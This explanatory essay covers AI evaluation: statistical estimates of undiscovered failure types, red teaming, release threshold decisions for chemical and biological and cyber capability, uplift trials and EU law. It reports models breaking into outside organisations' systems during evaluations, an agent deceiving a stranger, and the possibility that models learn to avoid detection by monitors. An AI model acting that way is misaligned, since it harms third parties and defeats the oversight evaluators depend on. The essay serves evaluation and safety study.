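If the 200 failures arrived in random order, each was equally likely to come last. Twelve of them were the only failure of their type, so there was a 6% chance that the last failure would be of a new type. The next failure should have about the same chance of being new.

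The 6% is the chance that the next failure will be a new type. If the researchers needed 10,000 attempts to find the 200 failures, the chance that their next attempt will reveal one is 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

The estimate also doesn't show how many types of failure remain undiscovered. A 6% chance that the next failure will be of a new type could come from 60 undiscovered types that each account for 0.1% of failures, or from 600 that each account for 0.01%. The calculation ignores severity, so these types could be trivial or disastrous.

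A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new types a larger sample will reveal. If researchers plan to observe t times as many further failures as they have already seen, they can expect this many new types:

new types ≈ t × (types seen once) − t² × (types seen twice) + t³ × (types seen three times) − …

If 12 types have been seen once, six twice and four three times, another 100 failures (t = 0.5) should include about five new types (6 − 1.5 + 0.5). The formula works well when the new sample is no larger than the original, but can become unstable when it is larger.

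These estimates depend on rare types, so they are unreliable when samples are small. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a language model answers the same question 15 times. Its answers have six different meanings, three of which appear once, so the estimated chance of a new meaning is 3/15, or 20%, close to the 21% set as the true value in the example. If one of those three meanings had appeared a second time, in place of a common answer, the estimate would have dropped to 13%. Even for the 200 failures above, a rough 95% interval runs from about 1% to 11%.

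### Software testing as species discovery

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies these methods to fuzzing, which tests software by automatically feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to find faults. Fuzzing has the same weakness as probing an AI system, because finding no fault in a week, or even a year, doesn't prove that none exists.

Böhme adapts a method from ecology to software testing. Ecologists who catch insects in a rain forest will find many of the common species and miss many of the rare ones. They use the species that turned up only once or twice to estimate what they missed. Böhme treats each input as an insect and the behaviour it triggers as its species. A researcher can then estimate the share of behaviours found so far, how much more testing is needed to find others, and the chance that the next input will reveal a new one. If the fuzzer has found no vulnerability, that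 chance serves as an upper limit on the remaining risk.

This requires each input to belong to exactly one species, but a single input can trigger several faults, so Böhme includes a second model for such cases. AI evaluators would often need the second model too, since one chatbot response can both invent a quotation and give a wrong date.

The same approach can change how models compare. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, repeatedly asked language models to list mathematical theorems, removed the invented ones and counted how often each real one appeared. GPT-3.5 named 868 real theorems and GPT-4o named 702. Adding an estimate of the theorems that had not yet come up reversed the order, bringing the totals to 1,064 for GPT-3.5 and 1,189 for GPT-4o. Similarly, a model with fewer known types of failure than another could have more in total.

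### Why adaptive probing breaks the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that each failure is an independent draw from the same population. Researchers who probe a system rarely sample this way, because they use what they find to decide what to try next.

Suppose they go back to each of the 12 rare types and try variations until they have five examples of it. They now have 248 failures and no type with only one example, so the estimate falls from 6% to zero. They may have learned a great deal about those 12 types, but they have learned nothing about the undiscovered ones.

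Telling testers to look for variety has the opposite effect. If they move on from each type of failure as soon as they find it, 20 failures will belong to 20 types and the estimate will be 100%. Automated attack loops can distort the estimate in either direction, depending on whether they reward success or novelty.

Böhme considered this problem because many fuzzers also build on inputs that worked. A trial ran one such fuzzer on six open-source programs, using 8.2 months of running time, and the estimates still became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. This is encouraging, but fuzzers work on a scale that probing can't match. Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for some 50 projects at the time, whereas a team reading transcripts may collect a few hundred failures.

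Böhme's estimates also cover only faults that the fuzzer can reach and the accompanying analysis can recognise. If researchers probe a chatbot only in English, even a perfect estimate can't include failures that occur only in Hindi.

The estimate also depends on how the researchers group failures. If they treat every difference in wording as a new type, nearly all failures will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. If they put every failure under "false information", it will be zero. They should therefore set the grouping rules before they count.

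Researchers can address this problem by keeping some of the testing random. Before probing begins, they can define a pool of prompts and draw, say, 2,000 of them at random. They can follow leads freely in the rest of their work, as long as they estimate the failure rate only from the random sample. The estimate will apply to that pool, not to attackers who use prompts outside it.

### False leads and hindsight

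Many of the oddities that probing turns up mean little. If researchers compare failing and passing conversations on 20 unrelated features, and each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one spurious pattern. They can check any pattern they find by testing it on fresh conversations, as in the Millbrook example.

A mistake in the test can also produce a striking result. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur describes an AISI network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. But a setup error had given both models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The results still show that the models could take over the simulated network from that position,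 but not that they could have reached it on their own. AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version.

In hindsight, the rule that a model broke can seem obvious even if nobody had stated it. The instructions in AISI's July evaluation listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope but, as OpenAI points out, they did not tell the agents how they could and could not use the open internet. Few people would accept this as an excuse for deceiving a stranger, but it affects what kind of failure occurred. Breaking an explicit rule and failing to infer an unstated one may call for different remedies and tests.

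First explanations can also be wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cyber evaluations, and it later found a fourth incident. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company's later assessment contradicts its July explanation. A test built around the first explanation might have measured the wrong thing.

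Once researchers know about a failure, they can search old records for similar ones. Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is reassuring but limited evidence that the search works. Even if they had been a random sample of such incidents, the 95% Wilson interval for the search's sensitivity would run from 51% to 100%. They had also prompted the search, so its designers knew what they looked like. And the search would miss serious failures that didn't involve internet access.

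### Failures that appear after testing

Some failures are too rare to turn up in a small test, and others need conditions that are hard to create in a short one. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, when Anthropic monitored the model's internal use. The company had been concerned about long runs in which the model works across networks, and a single day was too short to test many of those.

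Reports from real use also have gaps, because people report what they notice. A chatbot that insults users will generate more complaints than one that gives a plausible wrong date. Developers can reduce this bias by reading a random sample of conversations as well as the complaints, if their privacy rules allow it. They can then reproduce each new failure and add it to the test suite.

A fall in the number of failures found is hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious misconduct too. METR says it might become more concerned if a later model showed far fewer problems, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. To distinguish this from a real improvement, evaluators would need access to the developer's internal systems, which outside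 evaluators usually don't have before a release.

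## Combining the methods in a release decision

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether it has reached a dangerous level of capability. Test scores, expert ratings and reports of successful attacks inform that decision, and they often conflict. Developers explain how they reached the decision in a system card, a long document that they publish with a new model.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for new ones. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of the world-leading specialists they would otherwise have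 to recruit.

The CB-2 decision for Opus 5.5 rests on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The full reasoning is therefore in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

### The evidence on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic ran five automated evaluations and set a benchmark for each, a score at which it would consider the capability notable.

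| Evaluation | Threshold | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, with images | CB-1 | 0.221, the expert average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' safety screening | CB-1 | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Exceeded on both parts |
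| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | A specialised protein model | Exceeded |

Dyno Therapeutics supplied the two CB-2 tests from unpublished data, so the model could not have memorised the answers. In the RNA test, people had two to three hours, and the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. One of its eight attempts beat the best human at prediction. Its scores improved when Anthropic allowed it more time and tokens and showed it eight graded attempts by an earlier model, so its scores under the ordinary conditions were not the best it could achieve.

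Anthropic also had specialists in chemical and biological defence develop catastrophic scenarios with the model. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another rated it 0. No expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4.

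In a third exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using language models, and two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher than the other three, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best of the other three teams beat one of the specialists' teams on every measure.

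This is probably the strongest evidence that the model can replace expertise. But all five teams had the model, so the exercise had no control group, and five teams are too few to measure a small gap. CB-2 also sets a higher standard than matching a specialist in plant disease, because it concerns the best specialists in the world.

### What decided the result

Anthropic says it is hard to be confident that any model passes the CB-1 threshold. As a precaution, it treated Mythos 5.1 as if it had passed, because it had already done so with weaker models.

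For CB-2, the experts' reports outweighed the automated scores. Reviewers found that the model rarely proposed new ideas and kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. It accepted weak plans until someone challenged them. It sometimes misrepresented published findings, and it gave precise figures that turned out to be guesses. A team without a specialist might miss these mistakes, so Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace one.

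Anthropic describes both automated CB-2 tests as necessary but insufficient, so a pass was only weak evidence that the model was above the threshold, although a failure would have been strong evidence that it was below.

In a hypothetical case, evaluators start with a 20% chance that a model is over a threshold. They estimate that 95% of models over the threshold would pass an automated test, but so would 60% of models below it. A pass raises the chance to only 28%, while a failure would lower it to 3%. The model passes, but experts then find serious weaknesses in it, which they would find in 80% of models below the threshold and 30% of those above it. This lowers the chance from 28% to 13%, assuming that the test and the experts make unrelated errors.

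A developer might well add safeguards at 13%, given what is at stake. Anthropic similarly restricted Mythos 5.1's help with biological research that could be misused, even though it judged that the model had not reached CB-2. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that since February 2026 the company's safety policy has put less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall risk. The restriction fits that change.

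### Weak points in the judgement

The experts generally tested an earlier version of the model without safety training, rather than the one Anthropic released, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. Anthropic suspects that this version had somewhat worse scientific judgement than the final one. If so, the weaknesses that decided the result were partly due to the choice of version. The company found similar weaknesses in the final model but says that testing a different version modestly reduces its confidence.

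The decision also depends on how Anthropic words the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among its policy changes. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that a model used to meet this threshold, CB-2, if it could significantly help people who want to build such weapons, and now meets it if it can replace scarce experts. He calls the new version strictly harder to reach and accuses the company of weakening its policy. He also rejects the assumption that a shortage of top specialists is the only obstacle that matters.

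He is right that the new test is harder to meet. The biologists said Mythos 5.1 saved experts meaningful time, which might count as significant help without replacing anyone. Anthropic could reply that a threshold should identify the point where the danger changes, and that saving an expert some time may not change it. But readers need to know about the new wording, because the same ratings could have led to a different decision under the old one.

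Another problem is that Anthropic judges each new model partly against the last one. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning when the new model is about as capable as one that did not pass the threshold. The reasoning becomes less safe as comparisons accumulate. If each of five models in a row is 4% more capable than the one before, each step looks modest, but the fifth model is 22% more capable than the original. Evaluators can avoid this by periodically comparing a new model with the threshold itself.

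### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read the definitions, benchmarks, scores and rating scales for Mythos 5.1, and see a chart of each expert's rating, including one chemist's 0. Outsiders cannot read the scenarios or the conversations that produced the ratings, so they cannot tell whether that chemist found a real weakness or prompted the model badly. They also cannot easily repeat the work, because the version without safety training is not public and the released version blocks much of the relevant biology.

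### A contrasting decision at OpenAI

On 1 September, the day Anthropic published its card for Mythos 5.1, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework (*Path to Astra*). Evaluators can get fairly direct evidence about hacking from simulated networks, whereas Anthropic had to reason about biological weapons from related tasks and expert opinion.

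OpenAI also had the easier claim to support, because a capability is easier to demonstrate than to rule out.

Both companies released their models but gave some users more access than others. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic gave vetted users access to Mythos 5.1 and released the same model to the public, with stronger safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1.

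### Which method answers which question

| Method | Question it answers | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed automated test | How does this model compare with others on the same items? | Writing items and setting a human baseline | Treating a high score as proof of practical ability |
| Human annotation | Do these people think this output meets the criterion? | Raters' pay, time and exposure to disturbing material | Hiding disagreement behind a majority label |
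| Expert red teaming | How much useful help can a skilled person get from the model? | Scarce experts' time | Relying on a few people whose prompting skills differ |
| Automated attacks | Does any of thousands of attempts succeed? | Computing, and people to confirm the results | Counting a scorer's false alarms as successes |
| Open-ended probing | What goes wrong that nobody listed? | Reading long transcripts | Treating the findings as a failure rate |
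| Trial of human uplift | Do people achieve more with the model than without it? | Many participants and months of work | Recruiting too few people, or finishing after the models are out of date |

### When results conflict

Suppose the Millbrook chatbot writes no harmful election stories in 300 fixed requests, and then a red team gets it to write a convincing one. Both results can be correct. The fixed test shows that harmful responses to similar requests are uncommon, with an upper limit of about 1% on their rate. The attack shows that at least one other approach can produce a harmful story.

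The evaluators first confirm the attack. Someone reads the story and applies the criterion, in case the scorer made a mistake. The team also checks that both tests used the same chatbot version and filters. They then try the approach on 20 new requests, and it works 12 times.

Their conclusion depends on the criterion. If the developer promised that nobody could obtain such stories, the attack shows that the chatbot fails, and more clean results from the fixed test would not change that. If the criterion limits how often the chatbot produces them in ordinary use, the evaluators need to know how many people would try this approach. If one conversation in 10,000 used it, a 60% success rate would add only 0.006 percentage points to the overall rate. However, the share of conversations using it could rise quickly if someone published the method.

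Differences in what each test included explain some conflicts between results. Mythos 5.1 gave bad responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did better on Anthropic's website, where the company adds safety instructions. The worse result is more relevant to a business using the model without those instructions, and the better one to someone using the website.

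A difference between two models' scores may also come from the testing software. Before Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Afterwards, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which is sensible because the update reversed the models' order.

When experts disagree, the mean of their ratings can be misleading. The three chemists' ratings of 3, 3 and 0 have a mean of 2, which none of them gave. When evaluators want to know what the model can do, they should usually give more weight to the high ratings, because a skilled user may have found help that another user missed. The exception is when the experts who gave the high ratings were easily impressed. Evaluators can check for this by asking each expert to rate the others' conversations without seeing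 the original ratings.

Developers may also be tempted to discount an unwelcome result. In a simulated campaign to manipulate public opinion, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and the model was persuading simulated people. Those are good reasons to doubt the result, but the use of simulated people would have made a low score doubtful too. Developers can guard against this bias by writing down, before a test, what they will conclude from each possible result.

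### From capability to harm

An expert who rates a model's uplift is predicting what other people could do with it. A randomized trial can measure this directly.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus. They randomly assigned participants to have access to language models or only the internet. Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

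Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio, which here is 5.2 divided by 6.6, or about 0.8. But with only nine successes in total, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the models might have made novices much less likely to finish, or almost three times as likely.

The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on completing the whole sequence. A trial of this size would almost certainly have detected the effect if models had made people five times as likely to finish, but it would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting a doubling.

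Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with that probability would take about 530 people in each group. They also recommend that researchers choose a limit in advance and test whether the uplift is below it before claiming that a model is safe. These results would meet a limit of five but not two.

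Hong and colleagues found signs of a smaller benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that they were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The interval for that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the apparent benefit may be due to chance.

Written tests would have suggested a much larger effect, since OpenAI's o3 had already outscored most expert virologists on one of them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without them, but they answered questions and solved problems on computers. Laboratory work also requires practical skill, and a novice may not notice when something has gone wrong.

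The trial has other limits. The models date from mid-2025, and later ones may give better help. The participants were novices, so the results are much more relevant to CB-1 than to CB-2. A volunteer may also give up sooner than someone determined to cause harm. For these reasons, the trial does not show that Anthropic was wrong to treat Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a third condition in which the model works alone. This shows whether people improve the model's answers, pass them on unchanged or make them worse. They also suggest treating the uplift as infinite when nobody succeeds without the model, as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. In a small trial this could easily be a false alarm, because if 6.6% of people can succeed unaided, a control group of ten will have no successes about half the time.

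A large trial can take months, and developers release new models faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift. They would run a new trial only when the predicted uplift is high or as an occasional check. This would save a lot of work, but it requires many more trials than researchers have run so far. The predictions could also be poor for practical tasks, given the gap between written tests and laboratory work.

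### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models. Regulators presume that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, developers must evaluate these models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks (risks large enough to affect the European market or society as a whole). They must also record their evaluation criteria, measures and results, along with any internal or external red teaming, but the Act does not set a passing score.

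The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must choose methods that suit the model and the risk, such as question sets, red teaming and human uplift trials. They must also do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and elicit the model's capabilities as thoroughly as people misusing it realistically could.

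Signatories must test the model themselves and also bring in qualified independent evaluators. They are exempt from using independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and could not find suitable evaluators. Each signatory still sets its own levels of acceptable risk and reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. Most of that reporting is confidential, so regulators may be able to check a decision that the public cannot.

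The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Who should run the tests

Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They can test a model repeatedly during training, when problems are easier to fix, and they have versions of it without safety training. They know how to get the best performance out of their own models. Sharing an unrestricted version more widely also increases the chance that someone will steal or misuse it.

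The main objection is that the developer has a conflict of interest, because it loses money if it delays a model, yet it chooses the tests, writes the thresholds and interprets the results. The disputes over CB-2 and the manipulation test show how much these decisions depend on judgement, even if everyone involved is honest. An outside evaluator can also apply one standard to several companies, and a government institute may have classified knowledge that a company lacks.

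An external evaluator may independently check only some of a developer's claims. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic names METR and Frontier Design as external evaluators. Frontier Design had helped to run the crop disease exercise for Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) reports that it received no payment for its work on Opus 5.5 and had access to the model through an interface for ten business days. It ran five tasks to assess whether the model could greatly speed up AI research, and did not try to verify whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Someone who read only the launch announcement might assume that METR had also checked the biological findings.

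Outside testing can also create risks. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July happened while its models were working in, or interacting with, a third party's test environment. When two organisations share responsibility for a test, each may assume the other has checked the connection to the internet.

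For a decision like the one on CB-2, it would be sensible for the developer to run the tests and outsiders to judge the evidence. Before learning what the company had concluded, independent biologists could read the red-team conversations under confidentiality rules and decide whether the model could replace a specialist. This would cost far less than repeating all the tests, and it would check the part of the decision that rested on opinion. The biologists would still depend on the developer to elicit the model's best performance, so some of them should also test the unrestricted version themselves.
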